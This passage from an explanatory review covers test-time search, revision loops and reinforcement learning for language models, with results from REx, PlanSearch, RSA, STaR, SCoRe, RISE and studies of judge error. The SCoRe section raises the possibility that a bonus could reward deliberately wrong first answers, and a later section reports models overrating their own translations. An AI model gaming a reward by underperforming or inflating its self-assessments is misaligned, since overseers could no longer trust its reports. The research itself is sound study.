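$$\frac{1+Ch}{2+C+n},$$

which rises with the share of tests passed and falls with every failed revision.

Suppose $C = 20$, program A passes 80% of its tests, and program B passes 60%. Before any revisions, A's average is 17/22, or 0.77, and B's is 13/22, or 0.59. After seven failed revisions of A, its average falls to 17/29, just below B's, so REx then chooses B more often than A. REx can also start from scratch. It treats this option as an empty program whose $\theta$ is at first equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a fresh start sometimes gets the highest draw even when good candidates exist.

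The random draws also help protect the search against a misleading score. In the puzzle with the colored bars, which of two wrong programs ranked higher depended on whether the score counted cells or examples. A greedy search could keep revising the less promising program indefinitely, while REx would gradually shift to revising the other.

Tang and colleagues compared REx with a greedy search and two searches of fixed shape on competition programming, 40 ARC puzzles and 38 software verification problems. REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer calls to the model, though it was no faster on introductory programming problems. It improved speed more than the final number of problems solved. On the verification problems, it solved 73.7%, compared with 60.5% for a specialized solver.

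REx depends on tests to measure progress. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a revision changes the answer, which requires no judge. When revising, the model sees only the question and its latest answer, and it always chooses the most probable next token. If a revision reproduces that answer exactly, all further revisions will too, so the method stops revising and uses the remaining computation for a fresh attempt. A vote among the final answers decides the result.

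In the main test, on the MATH500 set of competition problems, about half of the first revisions changed nothing. Replacing those unchanged answers with fresh attempts raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.6%, which matched using the whole budget to generate independent answers and take a vote. The method took less time than voting, because the model can check a copied passage in parallel instead of writing it again token by token. On two of the five mathematics benchmarks, voting was more accurate by up to 7.3 percentage points.

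Revision's advantage over voting again depended on how many more answers it repaired than damaged. The two correlated at 0.76 across models and benchmarks. Where revision damaged more answers than it repaired, voting was 8.7 points better on average. Bilal and colleagues also tried a loop that kept sampling new revisions until the budget ran out. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget increased.

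### Why similar candidates waste a search

The 83% in the eight-answer example depends on the attempts being independent. If all eight are versions of one idea that has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right stays near 20%.

In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write five ideas for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs for each idea. For most ideas, either nearly all the programs worked or nearly all failed, so writing more programs from a bad idea was largely a waste.

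Their method, PlanSearch, looks for different ideas before writing any code:

1. The model writes about three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search".
2. The harness forms every combination of up to two observations, including none. Three observations give seven combinations, and six give 22.
3. The model uses each combination to derive further observations, and the harness combines those in the same way.
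4. The model turns each combination into a plan. The harness then has it criticize the plan as if it were wrong and write another, which doubles the number of plans.
5. The model translates each plan into pseudocode and then into a program.

Many of the observations are wrong, but they are meant to make the candidates differ. The critique in step 4 has the same purpose, so it can help even when the original plan was sound.

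With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 200 ordinary attempts included a working program for 55.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. With PlanSearch the figure was 77.0%. To measure diversity, Wang and colleagues had a model decide whether pairs of programs used similar ideas:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{number of similar pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Methods and models with a higher $D$ gained more from extra attempts. However, reaching 77.0% would require perfect selection among 200 programs, and PlanSearch often made any single program less likely to be right. Diversity therefore helps when a search can test its candidates, but may hurt when it has to submit the first one.

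According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), independent sampling levels off even when the attempts vary, because each further problem often takes exponentially more computation once the search has solved those that are easy for the model.

### Merging several candidates

Best-of-N discards anything useful in the answers it doesn't select. A wrong solution may contain a correct intermediate result, and a revision loop that is given only one draft can't use such a result from another.

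A simple mix of voting and revision keeps every distinct answer under consideration. In *Refining Answer Distributions for Improved Large Language Model Reasoning*, Pal, Chételat and colleagues (2024) sample several answers, show the model each distinct one as a hint, and weight the new answers by how common the hint was. In their example, the model is right 40% of the time at first, 80% of the time after a right hint, and 40% of the time after a wrong one. The next round is right with probability $0.4\times0.8 + 0.6\times0.4 = 0.56$, so on a yes-or-no question a vote would now pick the right answer.

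Parallel-distill-refine (PDR) also combines the reasoning. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) had a model write several drafts at once and condense them into a short workspace, which can be a summary of where the drafts agree and disagree or a few of the drafts themselves. The next round starts from only the question and this workspace, which keeps the prompt short. The last round produces one answer.

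On the 2024 AIME, o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long line of reasoning, 81.5% when it repeatedly revised a single answer, and 86.7% with PDR. All three runs used the same number of tokens on the path to the final answer, which measures waiting time and excludes discarded drafts. When the total number of tokens was the same, PDR scored 90.6% and repeated revision 90.4%, but PDR was faster because its path was less than half as long.

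Accuracy depends heavily on what goes into the workspace. On the 2025 AIME at the largest budget, o3-mini scored 83.5% with a summary of all the drafts and 72.1% with two drafts chosen at random. When the researchers put only wrong drafts in the workspace, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) keeps a larger population. In the main experiments of Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, a model first wrote 16 solutions. To make each member of the next population, it read four solutions chosen at random and wrote an improved one. After ten steps the harness picked a solution at random, without any scoring. These are the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, in percent:

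| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Revision of one answer, ten steps | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Vote | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| RSA | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

HMMT is another mathematics competition, and SuperGPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions that rely heavily on knowledge. Voting is the fairest comparison because it used as many answers as RSA, while the revision loop had only a single chain. RSA's lead over voting is one or two of the 30 problems on the AIME and closer to four on HMMT. Voting did slightly better on SuperGPQA, where merging answers can't supply a fact the model never learned.

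RSA also raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%, though the leading models of late 2026 score over 90% on the semi-private set without RSA.

Venkatraman and colleagues tracked the share of problems for which the population contained at least one right answer. On mathematics, this share stayed roughly level while the accuracy of a randomly chosen member rose towards it. Merging therefore seems mainly to have spread right answers already found in the first round, much as a good judge would have selected them. On programming, the share fell by 6 to 8%, so merging also lost some right answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar process on a pool of proofs and adds explicit scores.

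Agents can also share information while they are still working on their candidates. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code or formalizing a proof. They compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten, whose members could post findings to a shared forum. In both cases the program kept the best result.

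The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ samples is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N,$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for ten samples and 2.51 for 100. Ten times as many samples therefore add only about one standard deviation. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 agents. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts about 92 from ten teams. The measured advantage was somewhat larger than this, at 17%.

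One team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The 100 agents could share everything they found, but the program had only one team's result to choose from.

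## How does the loop relate to reinforcement learning?

The search methods described so far leave the model unchanged, so it has to spend the same effort again on the next question. Reinforcement learning spends the effort in advance. The model answers many practice questions, a reward scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The parts of the two procedures correspond closely:

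| | Self-critique loop | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A candidate | An output |
| Score | The approximated target | The reward |
| What changes | The answer and the text in the prompt | The model's weights |
| What improves | Later drafts of one answer | First answers to future questions |

### Raising the reward without moving too far

If training did nothing but maximize the reward, the ideal policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. In practice it shows up as repetitive and less fluent text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

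$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (not the damage rate, as in earlier formulas). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

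where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites the objective. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $J$ is highest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. These add up to 2.15, and dividing by that total gives the new probabilities:

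| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Multiplier | After ideal training | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 7.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The last column shows best-of-N with three draws, which needs no training. It returns A only if all three draws are A, which has probability $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. It returns C if any draw is C, which has probability $1-0.9^3 \approx 0.27$. Both methods raise the average reward from 0.50 to about 1.06, and they move about equally far from the starting model, with divergences of 0.30 and 0.32.

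The match is only approximate because best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of their rewards. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, ideal training would choose C more than 99.9% of the time, but best-of-three would still choose it 27% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which one rare answer is much better than the others, and best-of-$N$ stays well short of the ideal trade-off until $N$ is about 50. The paper's alternative also draws $N$ answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Its divergence from the ideal distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

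*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that when there are so many possible answers that ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $N F(y)^{N-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Since $F^{N-1} = e^{(N-1)\log F}$, best-of-N is then exactly the ideal policy for a different reward, $\log F$, with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Drawing more answers therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

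Reweighting can't produce an answer that the starting model never gives. An answer with a probability of one in a million is also hard to find, whether the samples are for training or for best-of-N. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, in which the method doesn't reach the ideal distribution, from a badly chosen reward. More training or more samples may bring the method closer to the ideal distribution, but they won't fix a bad reward.

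### Training on the answers that pass

Search and training can also alternate. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A slow tree search, the expert, chose moves by running 10,000 simulations. A neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate the search and then helped it select which moves to explore. This made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

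After imitation training, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, without searching itself. With the network as a guide, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. The network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the idea to written reasoning:

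1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. The harness keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The harness removes the hint before adding this reasoning to the training data.
4. Training starts again from the original model, using the kept examples, and the improved model returns to step 1.

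GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA this way. That was 12.5 percentage points higher than the same model trained to give answers without reasoning, and close to the 73.0% reached by a model 30 times larger.

STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which training should move the weights is then

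$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\;\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{z}_i \mid x_i)\big],$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the reasoning, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer and $y_i$ is the correct one. Wrong answers contribute nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as discarding them. Step 3 exists because a model that learns only from its successes stops improving once it can't solve any new questions.

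STaR's filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and STaR then trains the model on whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. SOAR avoided this problem when it trained on its own attempts at ARC puzzles, because those attempts were programs and running a program shows exactly what it does.

### Training a model to revise

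STaR improves a model's first answers. To improve its revisions, an obvious approach is to collect examples of successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked poorly. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems and then try again, with a prompt saying that there might be an error. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from their published figures, and all values are percentages:

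| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
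| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Imitation has two weaknesses. First, the model may learn to leave its first answer almost unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse. In the fifth row, revision never changed whether an answer was right. Second, the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. In a programming test, imitation raised the success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

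Reinforcement learning on the model's current mistakes solves the second problem but can still lead to collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward by revising well, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe to make the first strategy more attractive, in two stages:

1. Train the model to give a correct second answer, with a strong divergence penalty that keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't succeed by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to change it.
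2. Train both answers together, and add a bonus of $c\,(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second answer's reward, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With $c = 2$, for example, the second answer earns 3 for fixing a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The bonus could in theory encourage a model to get the first answer wrong, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total and two right answers earn 2. First answers to the mathematics problems were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus, so this doesn't seem to have happened there.

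Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised SCoRe's by 4.4, a difference Kumar and colleagues describe as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Almost all of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems on which revision made a right answer wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose by 1.2 points.

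Training the model to give a single answer yielded 61.8% accuracy. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher but required the model to write two answers. Revision also helped when combined with voting. With 32 answers per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent and by 10.5 points when half were revisions.

The gain from revision was larger in programming. On HumanEval, the model trained with SCoRe raised its accuracy from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. It fixed 32% of its wrong first answers and broke 6% of its correct ones. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so they don't know whether further rounds would help as much.

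A slightly earlier method, RISE, trains for several rounds. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the question and all earlier attempts as the state of a game, and the next attempt as the move. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and for each one the researchers get a better next attempt from a stronger model or by choosing the best of 16 samples from the model itself. Training then weights each example based on $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the ideal policy. The weights are relative to the average for each question, so that easy questions don't dominate.

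At test time, the model makes five attempts without knowing whether any of them is right, and a vote chooses the answer. These are the results on grade-school mathematics, in percent:

| Model and source of better attempts | First answer | Vote among five revisions | Vote among five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stronger model | 37.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B, stronger model | 35.3 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
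| Llama 3 8B, its own samples | 65.6 | 73.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, its own samples | 36.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |

Revision beat independent answers only when a stronger model had supplied the better attempts. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of training with the models' own samples and expected more rounds to help. They also expected RISE to be harmful on questions that require knowledge the model lacks, where it might teach the model to invent facts.

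### Checking inside one long answer

A reasoning model can run a similar loop without a harness. It reaches a candidate answer in the middle of a long text, writes something like "Wait", checks its work and sometimes changes the answer. DeepSeek trained one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without any examples of human reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the rewards covered only the accuracy of the answer and its format, but the model still learned to check its work.

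*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was rare at first but became much more common after step 8,000. *SRPO* (2025) also found that reflection and backtracking increased during reinforcement learning.

However, the behavior appears before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the model DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" while solving math problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models still in pretraining could correct planted errors when the prompt ended in "Wait,".

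These findings are compatible, because reinforcement learning can make an existing habit much more common. The ideal policy formula would produce the same pattern, since it multiplies probabilities the starting model already has. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the origin of "Wait", cites one report of self-verification emerging during reinforcement learning in a trillion-parameter model. But that report didn't measure how often the starting model used such words, so it can't show that the behavior was new.

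More checking doesn't necessarily produce more corrections. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point at which a solution reached a candidate answer, and people who checked a sample of these candidates judged 94% to be correctly identified. Over 90% of the stretches of reasoning between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first candidate used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

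These percentages understate how useful the checking is, because most first candidates were already right. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% with its full reasoning and 80.9% when a small detector stopped it at the first candidate. About 19% of the answers were wrong at that point, and further reasoning corrected a net fifth of them. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early, which would exaggerate the benefit of continuing. Stopping early saved 30% of the tokens but reduced accuracy more on hard problems, including by 5.8 points on the 2025 AIME.

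Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after a complete candidate answer. If a model corrected an arithmetic error halfway through its first solution, that counted as part of getting the first answer right. Their results therefore don't show that self-checking as a whole adds little.

Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first candidate answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the accuracy of first candidates by 7.7 points and the gain from later reasoning by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Training smaller models to imitate solutions with more reflection also mainly improved their first answers. Raising the share of these solutions that contained a real correction from 0% to 100% made little difference to accuracy or to how often the models fixed their mistakes. Imitation had similarly weak results in Kumar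 and colleagues' study.

Liao, Chen and colleagues tested recovery more directly in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025). They had models continue from a correct line of reasoning with the final answer removed, or from the same reasoning with the correct value changed by 1 or 10. Changing the value lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. These models could reflect at length and still fail to recover from one wrong number. Both are small models from 2025, so stronger models may recover more often.

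### Is learning through text reinforcement learning?

Tayal and colleagues trace the term "verbal reinforcement learning" to the Reflexion paper, where a model wrote notes on its failures and read them before trying again. They define the term much more broadly, as any method in which feedback in words shapes an agent's output, its training or the description of its task.

The label "reinforcement learning" fits Reflexion fairly well. The model's policy is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $m$ is its notes. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes $\theta$, while Reflexion changes $m$. Both use what happened on the last attempt to change how the model behaves on the next one. A person can read, correct or delete a note much more easily than a change to billions of weights.

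The label "reinforcement learning" is less helpful for Self-Refine, which revises one answer and then discards its critiques, so nothing carries over to the next question. That is closer to search. The label may also suggest a guarantee that the method lacks. Reinforcement learning usually changes the weights in a direction that should raise the expected reward, at least if the step is small enough and the estimate of that direction is accurate. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable theory explains when feedback in words will improve a policy.

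Even where the comparison works, the loop and reinforcement learning differ in how long changes last, which steps get credit and where the reward comes from. A bad revision affects one answer, a bad note can mislead a model until someone removes it, and a bad training run affects every later conversation. The same feedback can be used on more than one timescale. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent uses error messages to revise a patch, and its developers later use the record of its successes and failures to train the model.

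Working out which steps deserve credit is difficult for both methods. A reward for the final answer doesn't show which of several thousand tokens were responsible. If a solution contains a mistake and then corrects it, rewarding the whole solution can make both the mistake and the correction more likely. A written critique can point to the faulty line, although Self-Refine's critiques often pointed to the wrong one. Process supervision, which scores each step during training, assigns credit more precisely than a single final score, but labeling each step is expensive.

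The biggest difference is often the source of the reward. STaR, SCoRe and RISE all used known answers during training, whereas a self-critique loop usually has to work without them. Reinforcement learning can use an approximated reward too, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did with its trained judge, but then it has the same weakness as the loop. If the judge in the three-answer example mistakenly swapped the rewards for A and C, ideal training would raise the probability of A, the worst answer, from 60% to 83%, and best-of-three would raise it to 94%.

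## What goes wrong when the first approximation is poor?

The judge that swapped two rewards in the three-answer example was a poor approximation of the target. A loop can also begin with a poor answer. Accounts of failed loops often don't distinguish between these two faults, although running more rounds affects them differently.

Suppose the first draft is wrong, and the loop then writes new answers from scratch until the judge accepts one. The draft affects the final answer only if the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, a loop that would normally end with a right answer 90% of the time still does so 88% of the time. If the judge accepted half of all wrong answers, the same draft would cut the loop's success rate in half. More rounds can therefore make up for a poor first draft if the judge is good, but with a poor judge each round is also another chance to accept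 a wrong answer.

### How an early mistake persists

That calculation assumes the loop discards the rejected draft, but many loops don't. Self-Refine keeps every draft in the prompt, and a reasoning model continues from everything it has written so far.

Liao and colleagues found that models often failed to recover from one altered number. They also studied mistakes that models made on their own. They had two small reasoning models answer 60 AIME questions 64 times each. They cut each solution at the first "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach, and had the model give an answer from that opening alone. They then compared this early answer with the model's answer after its full reasoning.

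For the DeepSeek model, final accuracy dropped by 40% on average when the early answer was wrong. Hard questions tend to produce both wrong openings and wrong final answers, so some of this drop would appear even if the opening had no influence. To limit this effect, Liao and colleagues left out questions that the model always or never solved and grouped the other 38 by difficulty. The drop was 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest. The groups are broad, but the altered-number experiment, which changed only the opening, also suggests that a wrong opening lowers accuracy.

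They also built a test called LaBoR from wrong openings to competition questions, keeping only the openings from which two DeepSeek models failed to recover. Eight models then continued from the 53 that remained. Seven scored lower than on the same questions without the opening, typically by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored highest and lost nothing. The losses are smaller than in the altered-number experiment partly because no model solved half of these questions, so scores had less room to fall. Getting better at answering evidently doesn't always make a model better at recovering from a wrong opening. Two models fine-tuned from the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved more questions than it did, but they lost over 9 points to the wrong opening, while the original lost 3.7.

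An early mistake that stays in the prompt can matter for longer than the two-rate rule predicts, because it can lower the repair rate that the rule treats as fixed. Internal Coherence Maximization had a similar weakness when it started with a label for every claim.

A judge can also reject a poor opening before the model builds on it. Liao and colleagues had four models write 64 openings of 512 tokens per question, scored them with a small trained judge, continued only the best 16 and took a vote among the answers. On average, this was about as accurate as a vote among 64 complete solutions and used less than 30% of the tokens. Some of that saving would probably be possible without a judge, because a vote among 16 answers is often nearly as good as one among 64. A judge ten times larger made little difference, but openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained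 too little reasoning to judge.

### When the model almost never proposes the right answer

A judge can't accept an answer that the generator never writes. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the search needs $1/p$ attempts on average to find a right answer. Suppose a solution requires 30 yes-or-no choices in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete draft is then right about once in a billion attempts, so neither best-of-N nor fresh restarts will find a right answer. Researchers call this poor coverage, meaning that the model gives good answers too little probability for sampling to reach them.

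If the judge can check each choice separately, the same search takes about 60 attempts, two for each choice. But the judge then has to be very accurate. If it accepts every right choice and 1% of wrong ones, all 30 choices are right 74% of the time. If it accepts 20% of wrong ones, all 30 are right only 0.4% of the time.

Awasthi, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability*, analyze a way around poor coverage that retrains the generator. In one of their examples, a user wants a scenic route. A language model has a sense of what is scenic, and a program can measure how far a proposed route is from being connected. If $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the model's probability for solution $s$ and $d(s)$ is the program's measure of what is wrong with it, the goal is to sample from

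$$p_T(s) \propto \mathcal{L}(s)\, e^{-T d(s)}.$$

This has the same form as the ideal policy in reinforcement learning, with $-d$ as the reward. When $T$ is large, the solutions that $p_T$ favors may be exponentially rare under the original model, so drawing samples and rejecting the bad ones would take exponentially many attempts. The researchers' algorithm, ALDRIFT, approaches the goal in stages:

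1. Raise the weight on $d$ slightly, which gives a target close to what the model already produces.
2. Draw samples from the model, using a standard correction (the Metropolis–Hastings method) to bring them closer to that target.
3. Fine-tune the model on the samples, and return to step 1 until the weight reaches $T$.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that this needs only a polynomial number of samples if the model has reasonable coverage of the new target after each round of fine-tuning. Whether transformers meet that condition is an open question. In small experiments, GPT-2 learned constraints such as connectivity from a few such rounds. The method also needs a program that computes $d$ correctly, so it can help with a poor generator but not a poor judge.

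### Why retrying can't make up for a poor judge

Suppose the generator does produce right answers, but the judge makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false acceptance rate. One attempt yields an accepted right answer with probability $ps$ and an accepted wrong answer with probability $(1-p)f$. Call the sum of these $a$. The loop reaches attempt $k$ only after $k-1$ rejections, so if it keeps trying until the judge accepts something, the result is right with probability

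$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-a)^{k-1}\,ps = \frac{ps}{a} = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

This probability does not depend on the number of attempts. With $p=0.1$, $s=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, it is $0.09/0.27$, or one third. More retries make the loop more likely to return an answer, but that answer still has only a one-in-three chance of being right. Reducing $f$ to 0.02 raises that chance to 83%.

A weak generator needs a much better judge than a strong one does. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right, with $s$ still at 0.9:

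| Generator's accuracy (%) | False acceptance rate 20% | False acceptance rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 4% | 31% |

A judge that works well on questions the model usually solves can be nearly useless on questions the model rarely solves. This helps explain why over two thirds of the Erdős answers that Aletheia's verifier approved were fundamentally flawed.

The formula applies to questions of equal difficulty. When difficulty varies, retrying can make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the other half, with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.2$ throughout. The loop gives no answer if it runs out of attempts.

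| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned (%) | Wrong answers returned (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 12 | 27 |
| 2 | 49 | 19 | 29 |
| 3 | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| 10 | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| Unlimited | 57 | 43 | 14 |

The judge soon accepts an answer to most easy questions, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where accepted answers are usually wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if more attempts would require no extra compute.

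Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to check programs, and a more thorough set of hidden tests as the true target. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. As a result, some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

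Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, five or fewer attempts were best for all four models. At higher penalties, it was sometimes best not to try at all. Wrong programs increased steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. These models are old, but the limit applies to any generator whose judge sometimes accepts wrong answers. Better tests or a stronger generator raise the limit, but making more attempts doesn't.

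### Scores that rise while the answers don't improve

So far $f$ has been constant, but when a loop revises an answer to satisfy its judge, the judge can become less accurate from one round to the next.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate sentences into English and then refine their translations for ten rounds. The model scored its own work, and the loop kept a revision only if it scored higher than the last. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's translation reversed the meaning, saying that four healthy rats had developed diabetes. Two revisions kept this mistake and changed little except the style, such as replacing "added" with "elaborated". On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a human grader gave the three versions −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0.

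The grader also scored 50 translations by each of three models before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by an average of 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6, Gemini by 9.6 and 17.6, and GPT-3.5 by 19.6 and 21.9. The translations became more fluent according to an automatic measure, but the grader found no measurable improvement in their quality.

Some of this inflation would occur even if the judge had no preference for its own writing. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, and the two vary by the same amount. If the loop keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts, then on average half of that draft's scoring lead over a typical draft is real and half is error. Choosing from more drafts increases both halves, so the judge overrates the winner by more even as the answers get better. Xu and colleagues measured such an increase in LLaMA-2 7B,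 which overrated its translations by 8.8 points when it wrote one and by 20.9 when it chose the best of 32. Inflated scores alone therefore don't show that a loop has failed. In the ten-round experiment, the sign of failure was that quality stayed the same.

They also had three models paraphrase translations by a separate system, without telling them to improve the text. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but the models didn't lower their scores to match, so all three rated their paraphrases more generously, relative to true quality, than the originals. Selection can't explain this result, so it is better evidence that models favor text in their own style.

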